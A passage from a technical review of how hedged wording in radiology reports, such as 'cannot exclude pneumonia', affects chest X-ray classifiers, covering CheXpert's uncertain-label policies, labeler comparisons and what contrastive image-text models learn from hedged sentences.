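| Pneumonia | 2.44% | 8.34% | 10.78% |
| Atelectasis | 15.63% | 15.66% | 31.29% |
| Edema | 26.06% | 6.17% | 32.23% |
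| Pleural effusion | 40.34% | 5.02% | 45.36% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.26% | 3.52% | 15.78% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.23% | 1.42% | 10.65% |

Pneumonia has more than three uncertain labels for every positive one. The remaining 89% of studies count as negative, but few of those reports deny pneumonia. In a nearly identical set of 190,460 CheXpert reports, Smit and colleagues counted 1,851 that ruled it out (0.97%) and 168,055 that didn't mention it (88.24%). Training therefore treats pneumonia as absent when a report doesn't mention it, regardless of how uncertain labels are handled.

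Hospitals also differ in how often findings are labeled uncertain. In the Boston reports, the labeler marked atelectasis positive in 19.8% of studies and uncertain in 4.3%. At Stanford, the positive and uncertain shares were equal. Differences in patients and labeler errors may explain some of this, but the same policy for uncertain labels would still change far more atelectasis labels at Stanford than in Boston.

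### Five policies

Irvin and colleagues tested five policies for the uncertain labels, which they write as u.

U-Ignore leaves them out of the loss. For an image X with labels y, it minimises

$$L(X,y)=-\sum_{o}\mathbb{1}\{y_o\neq u\}\,\bigl[y_o\log p_o+(1-y_o)\log(1-p_o)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over the 14 observations and p_o is the probability the model gives to observation o. The indicator in front is 0 when the label is uncertain and 1 otherwise, so an image with an uncertain label for pneumonia still teaches the model about its other findings.

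U-Zeros counts every uncertain label as negative, and U-Ones counts them all as positive. U-SelfTrained first trains a model with U-Ignore, uses it to predict a probability for each uncertain case, and then trains on these probabilities as soft labels, which are targets between 0 and 1. U-MultiClass treats "uncertain" as a third class, so the model outputs three probabilities per finding. At test time it drops the probability for "uncertain" and rescales the other two to add up to 1.

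For each policy, Irvin and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 (a standard image network) three times and averaged the predictions of the ten best saved versions from each run. They then computed AUCs on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images, taking the majority label as correct.

| Policy | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
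| U-Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| U-Zeros | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| U-Ones | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| U-SelfTrained | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| U-MultiClass | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

U-Ones was best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation. Only two differences were statistically significant: U-Ones over U-Zeros for atelectasis (p = 0.03), and U-MultiClass over U-Ignore for cardiomegaly (p < 0.01). Both results are a little weaker than they look because, for each finding, the researchers chose the best and worst of the five policies to compare after seeing the scores, which makes a small p-value more likely by chance. They corrected for testing five findings but apparently not for choosing the pair this way.

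The drop for consolidation, from 0.932 under U-Zeros to 0.899 under U-Ones, could be due to chance. The paper's text calls U-Zeros the best policy for consolidation, but in its table U-Zeros ranks fourth of five. The three policies ahead of it lead by less than 0.01, so we can conclude at most that U-Ones may have hurt performance.

Irvin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how radiologists use hedges. They expect that "possible atelectasis" usually names the most likely finding rather than expressing doubt, and they suspect the same of "possible mild pulmonary edema". Consolidation often appears in the phrase "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The labeler marks both as uncertain, but when radiologists reviewed the images, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. If they are right, a single hedge in that phrase is closer to a yes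 for atelectasis and to a no for consolidation.

The paper doesn't count how often this happened, and the explanation came after the results. But the explanation is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, since reading hedges as yes should help when radiologists are underconfident.

Uncertain labels for cardiomegaly arise differently. Most are borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", where the radiologist described what was there but it is hard to decide whether it counts as cardiomegaly. Others come from vague phrases such as "stable cardiac contours". Neither yes nor no fits all of these cases, and treating "uncertain" as a separate class worked best.

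For their final model, Irvin and colleagues chose a policy for each finding: U-Ones for edema and atelectasis, U-SelfTrained for consolidation, and U-MultiClass for the other two. This is sensible if the goal is to rank images, but it means that an output of 40% from this model means different things for different findings.

### What each policy teaches

Consider all the X-rays that look the same to the model, and let q be the share of them with the label 1. If the model gives them all the probability f, its average loss is

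$$-q\log f-(1-q)\log(1-f)$$

The derivative of this is zero when f = q, so the best answer is the share of positive labels among similar images. The policies differ in which labels count. Write P₊, P_u and P₋ for the shares of these images whose reports received a positive, an uncertain and a negative label, with blanks among the negatives. A fully trained model would then output

$$f_{\text{Zeros}}=P_+\qquad f_{\text{Ones}}=P_++P_u\qquad f_{\text{Ignore}}=\frac{P_+}{P_++P_-}$$

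A model trained with U-Zeros learns how likely a radiologist is to assert the finding, given the image, while one trained with U-Ones learns how likely the radiologist is to either assert it or hedge about it. Suppose that among 100 similar images, 20 reports assert atelectasis, 50 hedge and 30 deny it or leave it out. The model should predict 20% under U-Zeros, 70% under U-Ones and 40% under U-Ignore.

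The other two policies also lead to 40%. U-MultiClass learns the three shares separately and then drops the uncertain one, which leaves 20 out of 50. U-SelfTrained gives the 50 hedged images the soft label 0.4 that its first model produced, so the average target is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.40. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the three policies would give the same result. Unless it is due to chance, the advantage of U-MultiClass over U-Ignore for cardiomegaly must come from how a real network learns from limited data. Irvin and colleagues suggest that treating borderline hearts as a separate class helped the network distinguish them from clear cases.

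None of these numbers is the probability of disease. That would be

$$P(\text{disease}\mid x)=a\,P_++b\,P_u+c\,P_-$$

where a, b and c are the shares of patients who really have the disease among those with a positive, an uncertain and a negative label, for images that look like x. U-Zeros gives the right answer if a = 1 and b = c = 0, and U-Ones if a = b = 1 and c = 0. If Irvin and colleagues are right about "atelectasis versus consolidation", b is high for atelectasis and low for consolidation, so no single policy can suit both.

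A model's average prediction over the training set should equal the share of labels that its policy counts as positive. For pneumonia, this share is 2.4% under U-Zeros and 10.8% under U-Ones. Radiologists rarely hedge about pneumothorax, so its two shares are closer, at 9.2% and 10.7%. If 30% of the patients with an uncertain pneumonia label had pneumonia (an invented figure), and the firm labels were all correct, the true rate would be about 4.9%. The U-Zeros model would then predict about half the true rate on average, and the U-Ones model more than twice the true rate.

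AUC can miss this because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If the images that radiologists hedge about look like milder versions of the clear cases, adding P_u raises the predictions without changing their order much, which may be why the AUCs for edema and pleural effusion barely moved. Testing calibration against the reports would not show which model's probabilities are closer to the truth either, because a model trained with U-Ones is well calibrated against U-Ones labels, and likewise for U-Zeros. For that we would need an independent standard, such as CT or radiologists' labels from the images. Irvin and colleagues measured calibration for their final model but didn't compare it across the policies.

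The derivation assumes an unweighted loss. Many researchers give rare findings extra weight in training so that the model doesn't miss them, and this distorts the probabilities further. If each positive label counts w times, the prediction that minimizes the loss becomes wq/(wq + 1 − q). With w = 20, a finding with a true share of 3.5% gets a prediction of 42%.

### A classifier that can read the hedge

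A text classifier can use the radiologist's hedged wording directly, while an image classifier can only estimate how often radiologists hedge about similar images. In *Hesitation is defeat?*, Manzo and Ive (2025) tested whether a text classifier's predictions become uncertain when the radiologist was uncertain. They trained BERT, a language model that processes a whole passage at once, to predict from Boston reports whether a patient had edema. The labels came from the CheXpert labeler, which marked about 20% of them as uncertain. Besides U-Ones and U-Zeros, they tried U-Random, which changes each uncertain label to yes or no by a coin flip.

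To measure the model's uncertainty, they made ten predictions for each report with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and averaged them into one probability p̂. They then calculated its entropy:

$$H=-\hat p\log\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The entropy is highest when p̂ is 0.5 and falls to zero as p̂ approaches 0 or 1. A correlation of 1 between the entropy and the labeler's uncertain mark would mean that the model's predictions were uncertain for exactly the hedged reports.

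| Policy | Correlation of entropy with uncertain label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| U-Random | 0.85 | 89% |
| U-Ones | 0.03 | 98% |
| U-Zeros | 0.02 | 97% |

Under U-Ones and U-Zeros, the model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to the radiologists' hedges, as the derivation predicts. Both replace the radiologist's doubt with a definite label before training begins. If U-Ones labels every report with "edema is not excluded" as yes, the phrase becomes a perfectly reliable sign of yes, and a model that has learned this association will be confident.

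The high correlation under U-Random is less impressive than it looks, because the coin flips produced it. They labeled half of the hedged reports yes, so the best prediction for any of them was 50%, where entropy is highest. The coin flips also lowered accuracy, since a model can expect to get only half of the random labels right. With 20% of labels random, the best possible accuracy is about 90%, and the model came close to it.

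U-Random therefore makes a model assign the same uncertainty to every hedged finding. "Cannot exclude edema" and "likely edema" would both come out near 50%, although radiologists mean different things by them. Manzo and Ive also had no images or diagnoses to compare with, so their experiment measures whether the model reproduces the labeler's marks, not whether it assigns uncertainty to the right patients.

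### Report labels against the images

The 500 studies in the CheXpert test set have two sets of human labels. Five radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and their majority vote set each label. Separately, radiologists labelled the reports without the images. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) found that the two sets often disagreed, partly because of hedges. For atelectasis, the report labels had an F1 of 0.595 against the image labels if every uncertain label counted as correct, and 0.230 if every one counted as wrong. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, which radiologists see clearly, the F1 was 0.863 either way.

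Atelectasis reached only 0.595 even with the best possible reading of every hedge, so other causes also matter. Radiologists leave out findings that don't affect the patient's care, such as an enlarged heart in an intensive-care patient whose doctors already know about it. They also write with earlier images in mind. One report in the test set described "decreased pulmonary edema", but the radiologists who had only the new image saw no edema. A policy for uncertain labels can't correct this kind of mismatch, because the report states the finding without hedging.

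Jain and colleagues then built a labeler, also called VisualCheXbert, that learns from images which findings a report's wording indicates. They first trained an image classifier on CheXpert and used it to estimate the probability of each finding in the Boston X-rays. They then trained BERT to predict these probabilities from the impressions alone. If the image classifier usually assigns a high probability of atelectasis to images described as "possible atelectasis", the labeler learns to label the phrase as a yes. Finally, a small statistical model turned the outputs for all 14 observations into a yes or no for each finding.

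In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared this labeler with the older one on the 500 test studies. The first three columns give the F1 of the labels against the radiologists' image labels. The last three give the AUC of image classifiers trained on each set of labels.

| Finding | F1, U-Zeros | F1, U-Ones | F1, VisualCheXbert | AUC, U-Zeros | AUC, U-Ones | AUC, VisualCheXbert |
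|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Edema | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged mediastinum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

For atelectasis, reading hedges as yes brought the labels much closer to the images, which supports the explanation by Irvin and colleagues. U-Ones also gets the overall rate about right, since it labels 31.3% of the training studies positive and the radiologists found atelectasis in 30.6% of the test images. But if U-Ones labeled a similar share of the test images positive, an F1 of 0.51 means only about half of those images had atelectasis. A model could learn the correct overall rate from such labels and still be wrong about many patients.

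CheXbert, the labeler that Smit and colleagues trained on radiologists' annotations, recognises hedges more reliably than the rule-based labeler, but someone still has to decide whether a hedge counts as yes or no. Its scores for atelectasis were the same as the rule-based labeler's, 0.30 and 0.51. The choice of policy also made less difference to classifiers trained on CheXbert's labels, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for atelectasis, so U-Ones may help training less than the first comparison suggested.

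The worst result in the table is the AUC of 0.30 for an enlarged mediastinum under U-Ones. A score below 0.5 means the model ranked normal images above abnormal ones more often than not. This probably happened because many uncertain labels for this finding come from phrases such as "unchanged" contours, which don't express any suspicion of enlargement. Radiologists also seldom mention the mediastinum when they have already reported an enlarged heart, so many truly abnormal images count as negative. As a result, the model learns something close to the opposite of the finding under U-Ones. The average AUC over all eight findings fell from 0.84 under U-Zeros to 0.79 under U-Ones, and this one finding accounts for the whole drop.

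VisualCheXbert had an advantage over the other labelers because its last step used image labels from the test set itself, though never the label of the case it was labeling. This step was decisive for enlarged mediastinum, where replacing it with simple thresholds gave an F1 of only 0.44. It made almost no difference for atelectasis, where the original paper reports 0.65 with thresholds and 0.64 with the full method. The gain for atelectasis therefore seems to come from learning what the phrases look like in images, which a contrastive model must also do.

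### Where the policy matters little

The choice of policy can't have much effect if the reports contain few hedges. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. It then trained one classifier with uncertain labels counted as yes and another with them counted as no, and found no significant difference in AUC. For the elbow, both classifiers averaged 0.80.

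They conclude that uncertainty in the reports did not influence the classifiers, but the experiment could hardly have detected an influence. Only 492 of the roughly 87,000 labels in the elbow reports used for training and validation were uncertain (0.6%), compared with 15.7% for atelectasis in CheXpert. A broken bone is usually easier to see than a patch of pneumonia, so radiologists may have less reason to hedge about it. GPT-4o also missed many hedges, finding uncertain labels in only 48 elbow test reports, while a manual check found them in 78.

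A CT result points slightly the other way. In *GreenRFM* (2026), an image encoder reached an AUC of 0.858 when training left out the uncertain labels and 0.844 when it counted them as negative. But the dataset uses the same code for "uncertain" and "missing", so the lower AUC may come mostly from counting unmentioned findings, rather than hedged ones, as negative.

### Policies in the test set

Researchers also apply these policies to test labels, which changes which cases a model is expected to call positive. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, used CheXbert to label 15,000 examinations from ReXGradient-160K, another collection of chest X-rays with reports. Of the 1,349 examinations in their test set, 45 were positive for edema under U-Ones and 20 under U-Zeros, so more than half of the U-Ones positives were counted only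 because of a hedge. Switching from U-Ones to U-Zeros also reduced the positives for atelectasis from 144 to 88, consolidation from 36 to 30 and pleural effusion from 66 to 60.

The average AUC of their single-image model hardly changed, at 0.643 under U-Ones and 0.651 under U-Zeros. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the model's highest-scoring images are false alarms, fell from 0.117 to 0.083. But a random guess scores the share of positive cases, which also fell, from 6.3% to 4.4%, so the model was about equally good relative to guessing under both policies.

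Shahid and Iqbal argue that the two policies define different targets rather than estimate the same truth. They are right, so researchers can't compare scores across papers without knowing which policy each paper used. A model that finds 20 cases of firmly reported edema has performed a different task from one that finds 45 cases of edema that a radiologist reported or merely considered.

U-Zeros remains common despite its poor result for atelectasis. *SpatialUQ* (2026) counts CheXpert's uncertain labels as negative and cites the 2019 paper as precedent, although that paper recommended different policies for different findings. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) also counts them as negative, in both training and evaluation. *CLEAR* (2025) instead replaces the single uncertain label with five levels, because cautious radiologists may choose "uncertain" even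 when a finding is likely. It also adds a separate flag for whether the report mentions the finding at all.

Researchers often test contrastive models on such labels too. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists in Cambridge label 650 X-rays and, separately, their reports. The researchers then ranked classifiers and contrastive models, including ConVIRT, by each set of labels. The rankings differed substantially between the two sets, and for some findings the best model on one set did poorly on the other.

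Fytas and colleagues let their radiologists mark a finding as uncertain, but left those cases out of the scoring. They call this standard practice and cite CheXpert, although Irvin and colleagues kept uncertain cases in the CheXpert test. Irvin and colleagues asked their radiologists whether an uncertain finding was likely or unlikely, and counted the likely ones as present. Leaving out uncertain cases avoids an arbitrary yes or no, but it also removes the images that even experts find hard to read. A contrastive model could score well on the remaining images and still be badly overconfident about those that radiologists hedge on.

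## What the contrastive loss makes of a hedged sentence

A contrastive model trains on the report sentences themselves, so it doesn't need a rule for handling uncertain labels. We can derive exactly what an ideal model with unlimited data would learn from "cannot exclude pneumonia". Real models fall short of this, and hedges are among the phrases they are most likely to learn badly.

### The score an ideal model learns

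Half of the loss trains the model to match each text to its image. Suppose the text is t and the batch contains N images. One of them is the text's own, so it comes from p(x | t), the distribution of images that accompany this text. The others are a random sample from p(x), the distribution of all images. If image i is the match, the probability of drawing this batch is p(x_i | t) times the product of p(x_l) over the other images. Dividing by the product of p(x_l) over all N images, which is the same whichever image is the match, leaves one ratio per image. As *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* shows, the probability that image i is the match is therefore

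$$P(i \mid t, x_1,\dots,x_N)=\frac{p(x_i\mid t)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(x_j\mid t)/p(x_j)}$$

The model's guess has the same form, with exp(s(x,t)/τ) in place of the ratio, where s is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. The loss is lowest when the guess equals the true probability, which happens when

$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}+c$$

The batch size N does not appear in the result. The constant c cancels from the fraction, so this half of the loss does not determine it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that the loss determines the ratio only up to a constant factor, and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) lets c depend on the conditioning variable, which here is the text. That would complicate zero-shot classification, because each of the two prompts could have its own c.

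The other half of the loss, which trains the model to match each image to its text, removes the problem. Its optimum is log p(t | x)/p(t) plus a number that may depend on the image but not on the text. By Bayes' rule, p(t | x)/p(t) equals p(x | t)/p(x), so both halves can reach their minimum only if c is the same for every image and every text. A constant c cancels when we compare two prompts.

The ratio measures how much more often a text accompanies images like x than images in general. A ratio of 1 means the text carries no information about such images. The formula does not use the dictionary meaning of the words, so if every radiologist replaced "cannot exclude" with the same string of random letters, an ideal model would learn the same thing from that string.

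### A thousand films

Suppose 200 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, and the disease is always visible, so there are only two kinds of image. Radiologists describe each film with one of three sentences.

| Sentence | Films | With pneumonia | Ratio for a diseased film | Ratio for a healthy film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 120 | 108 | 4.50 | 0.125 |
| "Cannot exclude pneumonia" | 200 | 60 | 1.50 | 0.875 |
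| "No evidence of pneumonia" | 680 | 32 | 0.235 | 1.191 |

The first ratio is 4.5 because 90% of the films described as "pneumonia" are from patients with pneumonia, compared with 20% of all films. The hedge is weak evidence for pneumonia because the share is 30% among films described with it.

At the training temperature, the two-prompt formula for zero-shot classification reduces to the positive prompt's ratio divided by the sum of the two prompts' ratios. With the prompts "pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia", a healthy film scores 0.125/(0.125 + 1.191), or about 0.09. If the hedge replaces "pneumonia" as the positive prompt, the same film scores 0.875/(0.875 + 1.191), or about 0.42. A diseased film scores 0.95 with "pneumonia" and 0.86 with the hedge.

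These scores differ both from the probability of pneumonia, which is zero for a healthy film in this example, and from the chance that a radiologist would have written the positive sentence. Of the 660 healthy films that received one of the two firm sentences, 12 (1.8%) received "pneumonia". The model's score is five times as high because the ratio divides by how common each sentence is, which amounts to assuming that both are equally common.

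None of this would show up in the AUC, which is 1 with either positive prompt because both place every diseased film above every healthy one. But at a temperature of 0.07, the similarity to "pneumonia" has to be 0.25 higher for a diseased film than for a healthy one, while the similarity to the hedge has to be only 0.04 higher, a difference that a small flaw in the embeddings could wipe out.

The same hedge could also come to mean "no". If only 10 of its 200 films had pneumonia and the overall rate stayed at 20%, its ratios would be 0.25 and 1.19, almost the same as those of "no evidence of pneumonia". Some radiologists in the Bangkok study of appendicitis evidently used hedges this way, and for a model trained on their reports, treating the hedge as a denial would be correct.

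Real films are often ambiguous, so a hedge can become a visual category of its own. Suppose that 100 films show obvious pneumonia, 200 show a faint haze and 700 are clear, and that radiologists write the hedge on 20, 150 and 30 of them respectively. The hedge's rate in each group, divided by its overall rate of 20%, is 1.0 for obvious pneumonia, 3.75 for haze and 0.21 for clear lungs. Ranking films by their similarity to the hedge would put the hazy films ahead of the obvious pneumonias. Sharma and colleagues found that radiologists hedge more on poor images, so the category might also partly reflect image quality.

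### Two writers and one phrase

Suppose two radiologists, A and B, each reported 100 of the 200 films with the hedge, and 10 of A's films and 50 of B's are diseased. For a diseased film, the ratio is 0.5 in A's usage and 2.5 in B's, so the hedge is evidence against pneumonia when A writes it and evidence for it when B does. If the text is identical, the model can learn only the pooled ratio of 1.5, which is wrong for both. The pooled ratio also depends on how often each radiologist hedges. If A had written the phrase on 300 films, with 10% of them still diseased, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the model would learn that the phrase carries no information about pneumonia.

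The model can do better if the two radiologists word the hedge differently. Suppose A always writes "cannot exclude pneumonia" and B always writes "pneumonia cannot be excluded". An ideal model learns a separate ratio for each phrase, so a researcher who uses either as a prompt unknowingly gets a score that reflects one radiologist's habits. When the alternative prompt is "no evidence of pneumonia", a diseased film scores 0.68 with A's phrase and 0.91 with B's.

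Images can also reveal where a report came from. Suppose B works in intensive care, where every film shows a marker, and A works elsewhere. Of the 1,000 films, 250 come from intensive care, and 100 of those show pneumonia.

| Film | All films | Films with the hedge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 100 | 50 | 2.50 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Healthy, marker | 150 | 50 | 1.67 |
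| Healthy, no marker | 650 | 90 | 0.69 |

A healthy film with the marker now matches the hedged phrase better than a diseased film without it. The marker does predict the phrase at this hospital, so the model has learned a real association, but that association would fail at a hospital that marks its films differently.

One can calculate how strongly training rewards each of these associations. In large batches, knowing a text's ratios lowers the average loss for that text by

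$$G(t)=\sum_x p(x\mid t)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}$$

For "pneumonia" this gain is 1.15. For the hedge it is 0.028, about a fortieth as much, because films whose reports contain the hedge are so similar to films in general. If the model also learns the marker, the gain for the hedge rises to 0.16. In this example, most of the gain from learning the hedge comes from recognizing the ward rather than the disease.

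*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* offers a parallel from speech. It trained a model, without speaker labels, to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among wrong ones. Simple classifiers using the model's features then identified the speaker, out of 251 people, 97.4% of the time and the speech sound 64.6% of the time. In another test, the wrong continuations all came from other recordings. Accuracy on speech sounds was 57.3% when those recordings were by various speakers and 64.6% when they were by the same speaker, probably because the voice no longer helped to find the match. The equivalent in radiology would be to fill each batch with reports by one writer or from one ward, though a result from speech may not carry over.

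### Another patient's "possible pneumonia"

In a batch of 128 pairs from the example with three sentences, a film with pneumonia whose report reads "pneumonia" is compared with 127 other reports. On average, 15 of these also read "pneumonia", 25 are hedges and 86 are denials. The loss counts all 127 as wrong matches, even those that fit the film, which are called false negatives. Even an ideal model gives the film's own report a probability of only 3.4%, the same as each of the 15 others with identical wording. Each hedge gets 1.1% and each denial 0.2%.

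Training then lowers the film's similarity to every wrong text in proportion to the probability that the model gave that text, so it pushes another patient's hedge away from the film about six times as hard as it pushes a denial. The hedge is a false negative here, because "possible pneumonia" reasonably describes a film with pneumonia. When the hedge appears in a batch with its own film, which has pneumonia 30% of the time, training pulls the two together. With unlimited data, the pushes and pulls balance at the ratio of 1.5. Under these conditions false negatives do no harm, because the model learns from them how common a sentence is.

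The balance breaks down because training sets are finite and many reports are unique. If each of n texts occurs once, the ratio within the training set is n for a text's own image and zero for every other image. The text is never paired with a second image that would pull it back. A powerful enough model can lower the loss further by memorising which text belongs to which image, using any details that distinguish them.

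*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* measured how common false negatives are in real data by using CheXbert labels to count how many other patients' images fit a given sentence. In 1,000 batches of 128 drawn from MIMIC-CXR, "no lung opacity" fitted 84.9 other images per batch, or about two thirds. "Lung opacity" fitted 13.7, and even "fracture" fitted 2.1.

If m images in a batch fit a sentence equally well, a model that uses only the finding can't reduce the loss below log m. For "no lung opacity" this minimum is about 4.45, while random guessing gives 4.85. To go lower, the model has to use something other than the finding, such as the exact wording, a marker on the film or a medical device.

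Researchers trained a standard contrastive model on 60,000 image-report pairs and tested its zero-shot classification during training. With whole reports, the mean AUC rose to 0.661 and then fell to 0.601, although the loss kept decreasing. With single sentences, it fell only from 0.682 to 0.665. An ordinary classifier with the same image network showed no such decline. The contrastive model's heatmaps for an enlarged heart drifted from the heart to markers and devices, and the share that pointed to the right place dropped from 39% to 21%. AUC also rose and then fell with a different contrastive loss, which scores each image-text pair separately, and on an artificial dataset of coloured shapes with overlapping descriptions. The result on the artificial dataset suggests that overlap alone can cause the decline. None of these experiments tested hedged sentences separately, so applying the results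 to them is an inference.

Larger batches made things worse. At 1,024 pairs per batch, the standard model learned almost nothing. The paper explains this by splitting the first training step into a part that teaches the finding and a part that singles out the paired text. With B pairs in the batch, the squared length of the second part is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

For "lung opacity", the counts above give a factor of about 15 at a batch size of 128, and the paper's count of 111.2 false negatives at 1,024 gives about 125. But the formula describes a single batch, and some of the unwanted pushes cancel over many batches. The batch size at which training fails must also depend on the set-up. Kumar and Marttinen (2024), in *Improving Medical Multi-modal Contrastive Learning with Expert Annotations*, trained a standard model on the same database with an effective batch size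 of 512, and it classified 53% of images correctly in a five-way test, where chance is 20%.

Windsor, Jamaludin and colleagues (2023) give an example of the ambiguity in *Vision-Language Modelling for Radiological Imaging and Reports in the Low Data Regime*. They used a report with no findings to search 17,652 images for the image it described. That image ranked 2,959th, despite its high similarity to the report, because so many other patients were also healthy.

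### Correcting the matches

*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* addresses the problem by counting a sentence as a match for every image whose report agrees with it. With single sentences, this raised the peak AUC from 0.682 to between 0.758 and 0.816, depending on the program used to read the reports, and almost eliminated the later decline. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because that program uses the same kind of labels as the test.

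Both versions list findings only as present or absent, and the paper leaves a finer treatment of uncertainty to future work. Hedges are hard to fit into these two categories because "cannot exclude pneumonia", taken literally, is true of a diseased film and of many healthy ones. If it counts as a match for every film, its ratio becomes 1 and the model learns nothing from it. If it counts as "pneumonia present", the model learns to treat it as a firm diagnosis. Neither choice preserves the ratio of 1.5 that an ideal model would have learned from the uncorrected loss.

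Splitting reports into smaller parts can increase false negatives. In *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding*, Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 36 parts of the body to their own passages in CT reports, which keeps a hedge about the lungs from becoming attached to the liver. Only 0.2% of the scans in their dataset were entirely normal, but a single organ is healthy in far more patients, so false negatives rose sharply. They added a correction for both healthy organs and similar diseases. The full method had an average AUC of 0.813 over 54 diagnoses, 12.9 points above a standard contrastive model, but this gain includes the benefit of matching organ by organ as well as that of the correction.

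### Batches, whole reports and encoders

An ideal model's ratios are the same for any batch size, but a real model can learn about a phrase only when it appears. Windsor and colleagues trained with batches of 20, and a hedge that occurs in one report in 100 would be missing from 82% of such batches. For hedges, this rarity is a more serious problem than the limit that small batches put on how much information the loss can measure. That limit is the logarithm of the batch size, or 3.0 for a batch of 20, and the three sentences in the example carry only 0.21 on average.

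The derivation also assumes that the prompt is a text from the training data. Most models train on longer texts, so an ideal model's ratio applies to the whole text. If "cannot exclude pneumonia" usually follows "low lung volumes", the training data may not show which of the two phrases is associated with a blurred lung base. The optimum does not specify a ratio for a short prompt that never occurred on its own, so the text encoder has to generalise.

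Kumar, Tuwani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction*, measured the mismatch between prompts and reports. They set a similarity threshold that 95% of real image-report pairs would pass, then checked how many images with a finding passed it when paired with a prompt for that finding. For edema, only 56% passed with a model trained on impressions, and 30% with one trained on findings and impressions together. When they set the threshold using only reports that described a single condition, these figures rose to 69% and 41%. Similarity to a single-finding prompt is evidently on a different scale from similarity to a whole report.

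The encoders also limit what the model learns. A text encoder usually starts from a language model, which may place "cannot exclude pneumonia" near "pneumonia" because they share a word. Moving the hedged sentence to its proper place lowers the loss by only 0.028 in the example, so training may never do it. Cosine similarity is also bounded, so at the temperature of 0.5 that Windsor and colleagues used, one text's ratios for two images can differ by a factor of at most 55. The example needs a factor of 36 for "pneumonia", and a finding that radiologists recognise more reliably would need a larger one.

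Kumar and Marttinen describe another obstacle, the modality gap, where image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions. In a model trained on internet pictures, even X-rays with different diseases had similarities close to 1. The gap would be harmless if it lowered every image-text similarity by the same amount, since the constant c would absorb it. Crowding embeddings this closely together is worse, because it can erase the small differences that distinguish a hedge from a firm statement.

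### Hedges as training templates

You et al. deliberately put hedges into CXR-CLIP's training data. They used templates written by radiologists to turn labels into sentences, so that the model could train on datasets that have labels but no reports. The positive templates for edema and pneumonia include plain statements, such as "There is pneumonia", and hedged ones, such as "Findings are suggestive of pneumonia" and "Findings are compatible with pneumonia". The negative templates include a plain "no" as well as "no convincing evidence of" and "no definite evidence of" a finding.

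These templates use firm and hedged wording interchangeably. A film with a positive label may get either kind of sentence at random, so an ideal model that learned only from the templates would give both the same ratio. One of the additional losses in CXR-CLIP, by You and colleagues, also pulls together the embeddings of two sentences generated for the same image. Radiologists distinguish more between the phrases. In the survey by Lakhani and colleagues, "suggestive" fell well short of certainty. "No convincing evidence" leaves open the possibility of weak evidence, unlike "no pneumonia." CXR-CLIP also trains on real reports, so it learns a mixture of the two usages. The published templates cover only positive and negative labels, not uncertain ones.

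On a five-way classification test, prompts built from the templates gave higher accuracy than an earlier set that combined severity, location and type of disease at random. The gain was 1.8 points for a model trained only on real reports and 4.1 points for one also trained on templates made from CheXpert labels. You and colleagues compared whole sets of prompts, so this doesn't show that the hedged templates helped. Adding labelled datasets tended to make the model worse at finding the exact report for an image, and they suggest this may be because the added data diluted the original text.

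### Hedges as prompts

*Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision-Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama et al., 2022) describes BioViL, a contrastive model whose standard prompt for pneumonia is a hedge. The model compares an image with both "Findings suggesting pneumonia" and "No evidence of pneumonia". You et al. adopted the same pair for their pneumonia test, but for pneumothorax they used "Pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax". A score of 0.7 in their paper therefore means something different for each disease.

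Boecking and Usuyama also tested how much the wording matters. They used X-rays labelled for pneumonia to compare BioViL with a baseline that used ClinicalBERT, a text encoder trained on general clinical notes.

| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | AUC, BioViL | AUC, baseline | F1, BioViL | F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings suggesting pneumonia | There is no evidence of acute pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.731 | 0.657 | 0.581 |
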